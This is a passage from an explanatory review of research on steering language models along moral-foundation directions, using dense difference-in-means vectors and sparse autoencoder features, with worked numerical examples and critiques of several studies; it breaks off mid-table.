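# Steering language models along moral directions: dense vectors, sparse features and how predictable the effects are

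## Moral foundations, model activations and the idea of steering

Activation steering changes a language model's output while the model runs. For each piece of text it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds another list, a vector, to some of these activations without changing the model's trained weights. Researchers have used the technique on sentiment, writing style and the refusal of harmful requests. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) applied it to moral values by steering 14 models and measuring how their answers to a moral questionnaire shifted.

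A smaller study from the University of Oslo is a simple example. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to Gemma 4-E4B-it, an open-weight model from Google. Six of the questionnaire's thirty items concern loyalty to one's group. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* gives an English example: "I am proud of my country's history". Gemma answered each item on a scale from 1 to 6, and its answers to the six loyalty items totaled 24.2, or about 4.0 per item. Andersen and Dichas then computed a vector from two contrasting sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal. They added five times that vector at layer 15 of the model's 42 and gave the model the same items again. The loyalty total rose to 29.9, or about 5.0 per item.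 They also tried the vector with its sign reversed.

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Loyalty vector, +5 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Loyalty vector, −5 | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

Adding the vector raised the loyalty score, as intended, but it raised authority by more and lowered care and fairness by almost eight points each. Subtracting it should have lowered loyalty but raised it by a point. Under both signs, the gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores also shrank, from 12.6 points before steering to 3.7 and 4.7 points afterwards. A vector that only pulled the model's answers towards one level would also raise a low loyalty score, even if it had nothing to do with loyalty. Andersen and Dichas conclude that their vector flattened the moral profile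 rather than steering one foundation. They used one pair of sentences, one layer chosen by custom and a strength tuned on a different model, so the result is weak evidence about what a better vector could do. But it is a good reason to check all five scores before crediting a vector with an effect on one.

### Five foundations, or one perception of harm

The questionnaire comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed to explain why moral judgement varies so much between people and cultures. Their central claim is that moral judgement draws on several distinct kinds of concern. The theory is descriptive, so including a concern doesn't imply that it is a good one.

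A boy who laughs at an amputee on the subway violates care, and a colleague who claims pay for hours he did not work violates fairness. Someone who belittles her own team in front of its rivals violates loyalty, and a pupil who openly mocks a teacher violates authority. Someone who spits on the floor of a temple violates sanctity, which some questionnaires call purity and which covers disgust, contamination and the sacred.

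Psychologists sort the five moral foundations into two clusters. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations because they centre on the well-being of individuals, as *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* explains. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. The split is fairly clear in the 1,282 Norwegian respondents whom Andersen and Dichas used as their human reference. Care and fairness scores correlate at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, while correlations across the two clusters range from 0.08 to 0.37. In the four studies of *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally.

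The structure is less well established than those figures suggest. Many hundreds of studies had used the questionnaire by the time *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that existing statistical models of it fit people's answers poorly. The paper proposed a new model. Atari and colleagues (2023), cited by Yu and colleagues, found that the relations between foundations vary across societies and that no single higher-order pattern holds everywhere.

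The rival theory of dyadic morality, which Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray set out in 2018, holds that every moral judgement rests on perceived harm rather than on five separate concerns. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* quotes its proponents' template for a moral situation: "an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient". The harm need only be perceived. A believer who condemns spitting in a temple may see damage to the community or to someone's soul where an outsider sees none. In support of this view, *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* points to smoking, which people long treated as a personal choice but came to condemn once it was clear that second-hand smoke harms children. Both sides of the vaccination dispute also argue from harm to children. *Moral Judgment as Categorization* objects that the template amounts to a set of necessary and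 sufficient conditions, whereas decades of research show that people's categories shift with context. Defenders of the five foundations can add that behavioural studies generally find several moral dimensions, but those dimensions correlate, as one would expect if they shared a common core of harm.

This dispute matters for steering because if a language model represented all moral content along one axis of harm, steering it along "care" would also steer it along every other foundation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested for this in three small models. He trained a separate linear classifier to recognise each foundation (six of them, since he included liberty) and compared the resulting directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average between foundations was 0.26,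 against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the foundations had distinct directions with a common component. Each classifier learned from only 32 pairs of sentences, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the common component is specifically moral or a more general emotional charge.

Neither study found the two clusters inside the models. Reblitz-Richardson's test was inconclusive because, with six foundations, no result could have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yu and colleagues found that fairness lay closer to authority than to care in 12 of their 14 models, and that loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14.

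In the first version of their study, Yu and colleagues took the separability of the foundations as support for pluralism over the harm account. In the revision, they warn against reading the geometry as a direct test of the theory of human morality. This caution seems right, because people write about betrayal and contamination in different words. A model that learns from their writing would probably form different directions for the two, even if people's judgements of both rested on a perception of harm.

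### From a direction to a different answer

A language model turns each token, which is a word or fragment of a word, into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and in Llama-3.1-8B it consists of 4,096 numbers per token. The residual stream is a convenient place to steer because layers add to it rather than overwrite it. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 15 therefore remains in the sum for all later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

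After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. On a questionnaire, researchers can keep only the logits of the answer digits. A model that gives probability 0.1 to "3", 0.6 to "4" and 0.3 to "5" has an expected rating of 4.2. Steering might raise this to 4.4 while "4" remains the most likely answer, so a user might not notice a shift that researchers can measure.

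A model's stage of training also matters. A base model has learned only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on instructions and good responses to them, often using human preference ratings. Yu and colleagues tested both versions of seven models. Base models follow questionnaire instructions less reliably, which makes their answers noisier. Instruction tuning rewards compliance, and Yu and colleagues suspect that such training pressures draw fairness, loyalty and authority closer together in several of the tuned models.

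Steering rests on the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, so that a text with more of the concept in it produces an activation lying further along that direction. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form the intervention is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is the steering direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the steering strength, which can be positive or negative. Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, with h = (6, −2, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The position of h along v is the sum of the products of their entries, 3.6 − 1.6 + 0 = 2.0. With α = 1.4, the new activation is h′ = h + αv = (6.84, −0.88, 3), and its position along v is 3.4, higher by 1.4. With α = −1.4, the position would be 0.6. The part of h perpendicular to v stays the same.

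The length of h in this example is 7, so the push is a fifth of that length. If 7 is also the average length at that layer, the relative strength is 0.2, the largest that Yu and colleagues used in their main experiments. Such ratios are needed because activations differ greatly in length between models and between layers, so the same α can be a small change in one model and a large one in another. The "five" of Andersen and Dichas is on a different scale again, because they multiplied a raw difference between activations without first scaling it to length 1. They also added their vector at every token of the prompt, whereas Yu and colleagues added theirs only at the last token.

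The arithmetic guarantees where the activation goes at the steered layer, but not what happens after it. The later layers are nonlinear, and the softmax flattens out near the ends of the scale, so if a model already gives nearly all its probability to the top answer, its rating can barely rise. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether a rating rises in step with α.

Finding a concept along a direction also does not show that the direction controls behaviour. A classifier may separate loyal from disloyal sentences along a direction that plays no part in how the model arrives at its answers. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction that does control a behaviour should cause or strengthen that behaviour, and removing the direction should suppress it. Removal means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along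 v. In the example above, this would turn h into (4.8, −3.6, 3), whose position along v is zero. Negative steering instead pushes every activation the same distance backwards along v, however much of the concept was present. Judged on loyalty alone, Gemma's loyalty vector passed the addition test. Its failure under negative steering is evidence against a simple loyalty axis, but does not test removal.

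### Early methods and the claim of predictability

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), they took the difference between a model's activations on two opposing prompts and used it as the steering direction. In the same year, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, in which they collected activations under contrasting stimuli and extracted their leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues published in 2024 with experiments on Llama 2, averages the activation differences over many pairs of opposing examples, which gives a more stable direction. Andersen and Dichas used a single pair, as Turner and colleagues did, and they name this as a plausible cause of their flattened profile.

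Yu and colleagues averaged over far more material, about 200 short scenarios for each foundation. They claim that steering a model along the resulting dense vectors predictably shifts its answers on the matching foundation, and that steering along directions built from sparse features does the same. Sparse features are the units of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions.

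"Predictably" could mean that the score moves the right way, that it moves in proportion to α, or that someone could forecast the shift in a model or on a questionnaire not yet tried. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for the first gives little support to the last. In what sense are the shifts predictable? How much does steering also move the other foundations and damage the model's general abilities? Does it matter whether the direction is a dense vector or a sum of sparse features?

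## Dense vectors: how a moral direction is built from examples

Researchers build a dense vector from two sets of texts that differ mainly in the concept of interest, such as scenarios of betrayal and scenarios of bad manners. They run all the texts through the model, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. This method, called difference in means, requires no further training, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the examples.

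### The recipe

Yu and colleagues feed a scenario to the model and record the residual stream at every layer for its last token, the only one whose activation can reflect the whole scenario. They repeat the measurement ten times per scenario and average the results to reduce randomness, although a model that merely reads a text should return almost the same numbers each time. At each layer they then average over all scenarios in a set A, which concern the target foundation, and over all those in a comparison set B:

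v_raw = (average activation over A) − (average activation over B)

Dividing v_raw by its length gives the direction v, which has length 1. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so one direction per layer for each of the five foundations gives 160 directions for one choice of comparison set.

Suppose again that the residual stream has only three numbers. Two scenarios of betrayal produce the activations (7, 3, 1) and (5, 5, 3), which average (6, 4, 2). Two breaches of etiquette produce (2, 1, 4) and (4, −1, 0), which average (3, 0, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number ranges from 0 to 4 across the four scenarios, but it averages 2 in both sets, so it is 0 in the difference. If we had used only the first scenario from each set, the difference would have been (5, 2, −3), where the third number is not 0.

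The betrayals lie at 6.6 and 7.0 along v, and the breaches of etiquette at 2.0 and 1.6. The two averages are exactly 5 apart, which is the length of v_raw. The gap would equal the length of v_raw for any two sets of texts, even random ones, because v_raw is made by subtracting one average from the other. A direction therefore has to be tested on texts that were not used to build it.

### What the comparison set contributes

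The direction changes if the same two betrayals are compared with scenarios of cruelty whose activations average (6, 1, −2). The difference is then (0, 3, 4), which gives the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its cosine similarity with the earlier direction is only 0.48, although both come from the same betrayals and a researcher could call either one "the loyalty vector".

Yu and colleagues use several comparison sets. In their main steering experiments, they compare each foundation with "Social Norms", a set of scenarios in which someone breaks a convention without doing anything immoral. The psychologist Elliot Turiel made this distinction between morality and convention in 1983. Because the comparison scenarios are non-moral, the resulting vector can contain whatever all immoral acts have in common as well as what is specific to the foundation. Comparing one foundation with the other four removes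 more of what immoral acts share. For some tests, they subtract one foundation directly from another, such as authority from care, which gives an axis with a moral concern at each end.

All of their scenarios describe violations. The care vector therefore points from scenes of bad manners towards scenes of mockery and cruelty, and adding it makes an activation more like one the model produces when it reads a cruel scene. This can still raise a model's endorsement of care on a questionnaire, plausibly because scenes of cruelty evoke concern for victims, but the method of building the vector doesn't guarantee it.

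Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, contrast virtue with vice within each foundation. They take seed words from moral dictionaries and have Google's Gemini 3 Pro write neutral openings, each with two endings of similar length and syntax. In one pair, set at an animal shelter, the narrator either shows compassion by volunteering or apathy by ignoring the animals. They subtract the average activation for vice from the average for virtue, again at the last token, and use the result to steer a Llama-3.1 model. Like Andersen and Dichas, they leave the difference at its original length.

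The shared opening helpfully cancels the topic, but virtue is also more pleasant than vice in every pair, so the five vectors may share a component for general approval. One of Hu and colleagues' checks suggests this. They inserted each vector into the model's activations and asked the model to name the moral concept. With the fairness vector, the model answered "Justice", as expected, but it gave the same answer with the authority vector. With the sanctity vector, it named the principles of doing good and doing no harm. Hu and colleagues take these answers as confirmation that the vectors encode their foundations, but a common direction of moral approval would explain them at least as well. The answers also come from layers other than layer 17, where the steering takes place. In the vectors of Yu and colleagues, general disapproval should partly cancel, because both sets of examples contain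 breaches of some kind.

Activation addition uses one pair of prompts, so its direction contains every difference between them, including wording and length, as the vector (5, 2, −3) in the small example shows. Averaging over hundreds of scenarios removes incidental differences, but not ones that run through the whole set. If every betrayal involved a sports team and no breach of etiquette did, the averaged direction would represent sport as well as betrayal.

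Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, developed an early moral variant of activation addition called SARA, short for similarity-based activation steering with repulsion and attraction. It was meant to push Gemma-2B, a small Google model, towards Kantian or utilitarian reasoning. For Kantian steering, the attracting prompt declared that only duties matter and the repelling prompt that only consequences do. As the companion post *Introducing SARA* explains, activation addition shifts all activations by the same amount, however close to the target they already are. SARA rescales them instead:

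1. It collects the activations for every token of three prompts: the one to be steered, the attracting one and the repelling one.
2. It reduces the three tables of numbers to a common size with singular value decomposition, a method that keeps the patterns accounting for most of the variation.
3. It measures how similar the steered prompt's activations are to those of each of the other two.
4. It multiplies the steered prompt's activations by factors computed from the difference between the two similarities.

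Tlaie asked Gemma whether someone should report a parent who had committed a crime. In the published examples, Gemma recommended reporting the parent whether it was steered with SARA, with activation addition or not at all, and only its arguments changed. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus then classified the answers by school of ethics, and SARA moved more of them to the intended school than activation addition did with the same prompts. The comparison used only one dilemma, with five samples per layer. The example of a utilitarian answer also appeals to human rights and accountability, which are not typical utilitarian grounds. A reader of the post doubted that the largest components of the decomposition would preserve meaning, and Tlaie offered only an intuition that they do. Yu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both went back to plain averages.

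### The scenarios and their checks

Yu and colleagues started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a standard set of one-sentence scenarios that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. They used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to write the additional scenarios for each category. For emotional harm, they requested single sentences of fewer than 25 words in the style of the originals, which typically begin "You see". The prompt excluded physical harm, threats, authority roles and group conflict, since these would mix in other foundations. They also requested twelve scenarios in each of ten everyday settings, so that no single setting would dominate the average. In one of the generated scenarios, a teenager laughs loudly at a person fumbling with groceries on the sidewalk.

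| Category | Scenarios | Average words | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 242 | 14.1 | −0.07 |
| Fairness | 217 | 12.9 | +0.04 |
| Loyalty | 216 | 14.7 | +0.21 |
| Authority | 217 | 13.0 | −0.19 |
| Sanctity | 217 | 12.6 | −0.03 |
| Social Norms | 216 | 11.9 | +0.01 |

Human experts reviewed every generated scenario for clarity and for the correct label. In a separate survey, 39 people, mainly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, rated how wrong the acts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The original scenarios averaged 3.45 and the generated ones 3.31. The difference was not statistically significant, and an equivalence test placed it within the margin of about 0.3 points that Yu and colleagues had set as negligible. Wrongness ratings don't measure whether readers agree with a scenario's label, for example whether they see betrayal in a scenario labeled loyalty,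 so the evidence for the labels comes from the experts' review.

The sentiment scores come from VADER, a program that rates the emotional tone of words from −1 to +1. Yu and colleagues used them to check whether the moral scenarios are simply more negative than the conventional ones, in which case every "moral" direction might be a direction of unpleasantness. Loyalty scenarios are more positive in tone than the Social Norms set, and authority scenarios are more negative. The five foundations therefore don't share one tone, but tone could still affect the loyalty and authority vectors, in opposite ways.

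The scenarios for all five foundations are longer on average than the conventional ones, although Yu and colleagues also describe the lengths as comparable. The loyalty scenarios are longer by 2.8 words, or about 1.7 standard deviations, so part of the loyalty vector might encode sentence length. Testing the vectors on a quite different kind of text partly guards against this, because a component for length or tone would probably do little there to distinguish moral from non-moral text.

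### Testing the directions on Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues ran that test on the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, about 61,000 posts in which human annotators had marked the moral concerns. They kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label. They gave the model the bare text of each post, recorded the activation at the last token and computed its position along each foundation's vector, as in the small example. If the loyalty vector has captured something general, posts about loyalty should lie further along it than posts from the non-moral baseline.

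To measure how much further, they used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one would have to move the values of one group to turn them into the values of the other. For two groups of equal size, one sorts both and averages the gaps between partners. If three loyalty posts lie at 3, 5 and 10 and three baseline posts at 2, 4 and 6, the gaps are 1, 1 and 4 and the distance is 2. Like a raw steering strength, that number isn't comparable across models or layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the raw distance rises steeply in the last four layers, where the activations themselves have also grown. Yu and colleagues therefore divide it by the typical spread of values within a group:

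W̃ = W / σ_pooled

In the example, σ_pooled is about 2.9, so the standardized distance is about 0.69. When one group is a shifted copy of the other, W̃ equals the difference between their averages measured in standard deviations, known as Cohen's d.

Yu and colleagues report the best layer for each of the 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations. The standardized distances range from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority has the highest median across the models, at 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, at 0.24. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B separates the posts best, with an average of 0.59 and the overall maximum of 0.71 for sanctity. Because these are all base models, Yu and colleagues conclude that the foundations emerge from predicting text alone.

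These separations are real but modest. In the same analysis with AUC, the median is 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation lies further along the vector than a randomly chosen baseline post, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These figures somewhat overstate how well the vectors separate posts, because the filtering left only clear cases in the corpus, and Yu and colleagues chose the best of several dozen layers using the same posts on which they reported the result.

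At some layers the order is reversed, and posts about a foundation lie less far along its vector than baseline posts. The best-layer figures exclude these layers. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a third of the layers are reversed on average across the foundations, and the loyalty separation stays near zero throughout the late layers. Qwen2.5-7B has no reversals, but the larger 14B and 32B versions have many in their middle layers, so size alone doesn't make the directions more stable. A reversal is a reason for caution when steering at that layer, because the vector points toward the foundation in the scenarios but away from it in the posts.

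Instruction tuning has no uniform effect on the separations. Yu and colleagues compared each base model with its tuned version at the layer that was best for the base model:

- In Llama-3.1-8B the separation for care rose by 0.35, and in Mistral-7B the one for sanctity rose by 0.25.
- In Qwen2.5-7B all five fell, by between 0.09 and 0.34.
- Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed, and the larger Qwen models mostly declined a little.

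Using the base model's best layer puts the tuned version at a disadvantage, so some decline is expected even if tuning does nothing. The increases in Llama and Mistral are stronger evidence because they occurred despite that bias. Tuning also made the Llama directions far more consistent, cutting the share of reversed layers from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model. Yu and colleagues describe this as selectively rewiring structure that the base model already had. The figures support that reading, although the structure was faint in some base models.

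### Which foundations lie close together

Yu and colleagues compared the foundations by building directions that each contrast two of them and measuring how far apart the posts about one foundation were from the posts about the other along that direction. A small distance means that the model's activations for the two foundations hardly differ along that direction.

Loyalty and authority nearly coincide in every model, with distances ranging from 0.06 in Mistral-7B-Instruct to 0.27 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Sanctity is well separated from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, its distance from authority is 0.82, compared with 0.07 for loyalty. Only the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B have fairness closer to care than to authority, as the individualizing and binding clusters would predict. In most models, fairness, loyalty and authority are close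 together, with care and sanctity farther away on either side.

A small distance on this map can arise because the model merges two foundations or because the contrast direction doesn't carry over from scenarios to Reddit posts. The second explanation may apply to loyalty and authority, whose scenarios differ more in tone than those of any other pair (+0.21 and −0.19). The direction between them may partly follow tone, which would be of little help in sorting the posts. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

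The study by Hu and colleagues provides some independent support, using different sentences and a different method. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to sort sentences into ten classes, virtue and vice for each foundation. Its confidence was highest for sanctity, and it tended to confuse authority with loyalty. Its accuracy peaked at 65.6% at layer 17, compared with 10% for guessing. That looks much better than the results on Reddit, but the task was easier because the probe was trained and tested on the same type of artificial sentence, each built around a word from a moral dictionary. That vocabulary may partly explain why loyalty and authority appear close, since words for group unity and for hierarchy often occur together.

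### Do the directions carry over to Chinese?

Hu and colleagues tested whether moral directions carry over between languages, using 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese sentences. A direction that only tracked certain English words should be useless in Chinese. For each virtue and vice, they trained one probe per language to distinguish that class from the other nine, then applied each probe to the other language's sentences.

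Transfer between English and Chinese varied greatly by foundation. Probes for the vice side of sanctity, which covers filth and desecration, transferred well in both directions. Probes for unfairness, the virtue of loyalty and defiance of authority transferred poorly in both. For several other classes, transfer worked better in one direction. Chinese probes for care did about 28 percentage points better on English sentences than English probes did on Chinese ones, and the gap for betrayal was similar. English probes did better for the virtue sides of sanctity and authority, by about 30 and 22 points.

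Hu and colleagues attribute the gaps to culture. They suggest, for example, that the Chinese representation of care includes the Confucian ideal of *ren*, a broad benevolence that contains the English notion. That is possible, but the two dictionaries also define the categories differently. The Chinese one counts an official's refusal of bribes as loyalty, where an English-speaking reader would expect fairness, and it lists public protest as a vice against authority. A probe trained on one set of definitions will make mistakes on the other even if the model represents the acts identically in both languages. The larger Chinese training set may also have helped the Chinese probes, though it can't explain the classes in which the English probes did better. The experiment gives good evidence of a shared direction for degradation but weaker evidence for the rest, so there is little reason to assume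 that a loyalty vector built from English examples means the same thing in Chinese.

### Separating texts and controlling answers

All of these tests check whether a direction separates texts, but a direction that does so may not control the model's answers. Even if it does, the reason may have nothing to do with morality.

Gao, Peng and colleagues demonstrated this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), using difference-in-means vectors for social norms. Their examples came from NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. Each prompt listed the three labels as options A, B and C, and the researchers read the activations just before the model's answer. They then kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. Suppose "expected" moves from option C to option A. The vector should now favour A if it carries the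 meaning, but still favour C if it carries the letter.

Averaged over four models, steering affected the answer letter more than the intended meaning. With the original lettering, it raised the target's score relative to its rival by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. Under the five other letterings, the original letters still gained between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the intended meaning ranged from a loss of 0.97 to a gain of 2.18. However, in a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, steering affected the meaning more than the letter in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and also in the four models together on a different set of moral judgements.

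The letter effect depended mostly on where Gao and colleagues read the activations. It almost vanished when they read them at the end of the scenario, before the question and its options appeared. Yu and colleagues build their vectors from scenarios without answer options, so their vectors can't have picked up answer symbols in this way.

A second finding by Gao and colleagues is relevant to every dense vector. They split their vector into two parts, one along the directions that most affect the choice of letter and one containing the remainder. The first part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder produced about 1%. In the small example, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has 36% of its squared length in the first number and 64% in the second. If the later layers used only the first number to choose an answer, the second would not affect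 that choice, though it would still help to separate betrayals from bad manners.

The layers that Yu and colleagues selected also suggest that the layers that separate the examples most clearly may not be the ones where steering has the most effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Reddit posts separate more and more clearly towards the final layers, but they chose to steer at layer 3 when they tested the model's general abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the separation also emerges mainly in the final layers, but they chose layer 14 of 32 for the same purpose. Part of this gap comes from their selection rule, which ranks layers by the effect per unit of α. This favours early layers, where activations have smaller norms and the same α changes them proportionally more.

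## Sparse features: how they are learned, chosen and used to steer

The thousands of numbers in a dense vector for loyalty don't show which part comes from betrayal and which from tone or sentence length. To separate these influences, researchers want to break activations into parts that each have one meaning. The model's own neurons, units inside a layer that each output one number, are poor candidates because each typically responds to several unrelated things.

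### From mixed neurons to sparse features

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent. It can use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. The first neuron's output then depends on all three concepts, and an output of −0.5 could mean either the second or the third. The two neurons together still identify the concept if only one is present at a time. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere much less.

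A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from a large collection of activations. It has two halves, which Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, write as:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies the function σ, which sets negative results to zero. The result, f, contains each sparse feature's value for this activation. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's decoder direction, then adds up the results and a bias to get the reconstruction ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec. The difference between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error.

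In the earlier example, the average activations were (6, 4, 2) for betrayals and (3, 0, 2) for breaches of etiquette. Suppose an autoencoder has no biases and four decoder directions, d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d₂ = (1, 0, 0), d₃ = (0, 1, 0) and d₄ = (0, 0, 1). The betrayal average is 5d₁ + 3d₂ + 2d₄, and the etiquette average is 3d₂ + 2d₄. They differ only in the first feature, which a researcher might reasonably label "betrayal".

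But the betrayal activation is also 6d₂ + 4d₃ + 2d₄, with no betrayal feature at all. With more directions than dimensions, many exact descriptions exist, and the training rule has to select one. Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, train their autoencoders to minimise this loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the feature values, weighted by λ. In the example, the values 5, 3 and 2 add up to 10, while 6, 4 and 2 add up to 12, so the description with the betrayal feature has the lower loss. Li and colleagues also rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. Otherwise the network could halve all the values and double the lengths of the directions, which would reduce the penalty without making the description sparser.

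Other autoencoders limit the number of active features directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the betrayal activation becomes 5d₁ + 3d₂ = (6, 4, 0), and the reconstruction error is (0, 0, 2). Yu and colleagues used published autoencoders of this general kind, which were available for four of their 14 models. The one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features and uses 64 for a typical token, or roughly one in 2,000.

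### Three ways to intervene

The simplest way to steer with a sparse feature is to add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation. This is the same operation as steering with a dense vector, and it adds the same vector whether or not the feature was already active.

Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value instead. If the feature's value is f₁ and the researcher wants c, the intervention adds (c − f₁)d₁, so the size of the change depends on the text. Clamping a feature to zero removes it where it is active and does nothing elsewhere.

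Researchers can also edit one or more feature values, run the decoder and replace the original activation with the output. This loses any part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, unless they add that part back. The table shows all three operations applied to the betrayal feature, using the autoencoder with k = 2 for the last row.

| Operation | Betrayal, (6, 4, 2) | Etiquette, (3, 0, 2) |
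|---|---|---|
| Add 3d₁ | (7.8, 6.4, 2) | (4.8, 2.4, 2) |
| Clamp the feature to 8 | (7.8, 6.4, 2) | (7.8, 6.4, 2) |
| Set it to 8 and reconstruct | (7.8, 6.4, 0) | (7.8, 6.4, 2) |

Clamping erases the difference between the two activations, which addition preserves. Reconstruction also erases the third number of the betrayal activation, which had nothing to do with the edit. Experiments that replace activations with edited reconstructions therefore need a control with unedited reconstructions.

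### Choosing the features

An autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers have to find the ones related to morality. At every fourth layer, Yu and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and their dense vector contrasting a foundation with Social Norms, then keep the ten features with the highest similarity. In the two Llama models, these features align with the dense vectors far better than a random baseline at all the layers examined. The alignment peaks at layer 19 in the base version and layer 15 in the tuned one. In the Qwen models, it is highest near the ends of the network.

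This method takes little compute, since it requires no further runs of the language model, but any faults in the dense vector also affect the ranking. If the loyalty vector partly encodes sentence length, features for sentence length will rank higher too. A feature can also rank high without ever being active on the moral scenarios.

Another way to choose features is to read their descriptions and pick those that seem relevant. A language model usually writes these descriptions after seeing the texts on which each feature is most active. Researchers can also compare feature values across groups of texts. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B's answers to questions such as "what fascinates you?". They split 2,000 such answers by whether they contained philosophical words the model often uses, added about 2,000 answers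 to practical requests such as recipes, and ranked features by how much more active they were in the philosophical group than in the other two.

All of these methods ignore how steering with a feature changes the output. Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that a feature's influence on the output predicts its usefulness for steering better than the inputs that activate it, which have little predictive power. Benchmarks such as AxBench had reported that sparse features steer less well than simpler methods, and selecting features by their influence closes most of that gap. The result makes sense because the encoder determines when a feature is active, but steering uses only the decoder direction, and later layers may make little use of that direction in predicting the next word.

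*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms across several tasks and steering methods that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. One reason is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder spreads a single concept over several similar features, some of which score too low to be chosen. The study also found that features resembling the direction of a trained classifier tended to steer about equally well. This gives some support to Yu and colleagues' use of a reference direction, although theirs is a difference of averages rather than a classifier's direction.

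Measuring how every candidate feature affects the output takes a lot of computation, so Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict it from the autoencoder's weights. For each feature, they counted how many other decoder directions lie close to its own and recorded how similar the nearest ones are. These two quantities partly predicted how strongly one must push a feature to obtain a fixed effect, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B they predicted only whether a feature responded at all, and in both models tested the prediction weakened in deep layers. The method could help to discard features that are unlikely to respond, but it is too imprecise to set a steering strength.

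### What the moral features respond to

To find out what their selected features represent, Yu and colleagues ran 50,000 web documents through each model. For each feature, they retrieved the 40 documents where its value was highest and extracted the passage around the peak, up to 64 tokens on either side. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then described what the passages had in common. They prompted it to start with a neutral description and to name a moral foundation only if the evidence was strong. Three psychologists and two computer science students checked the features it had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of the cases.

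The published lists contain the following numbers of features for each foundation:

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
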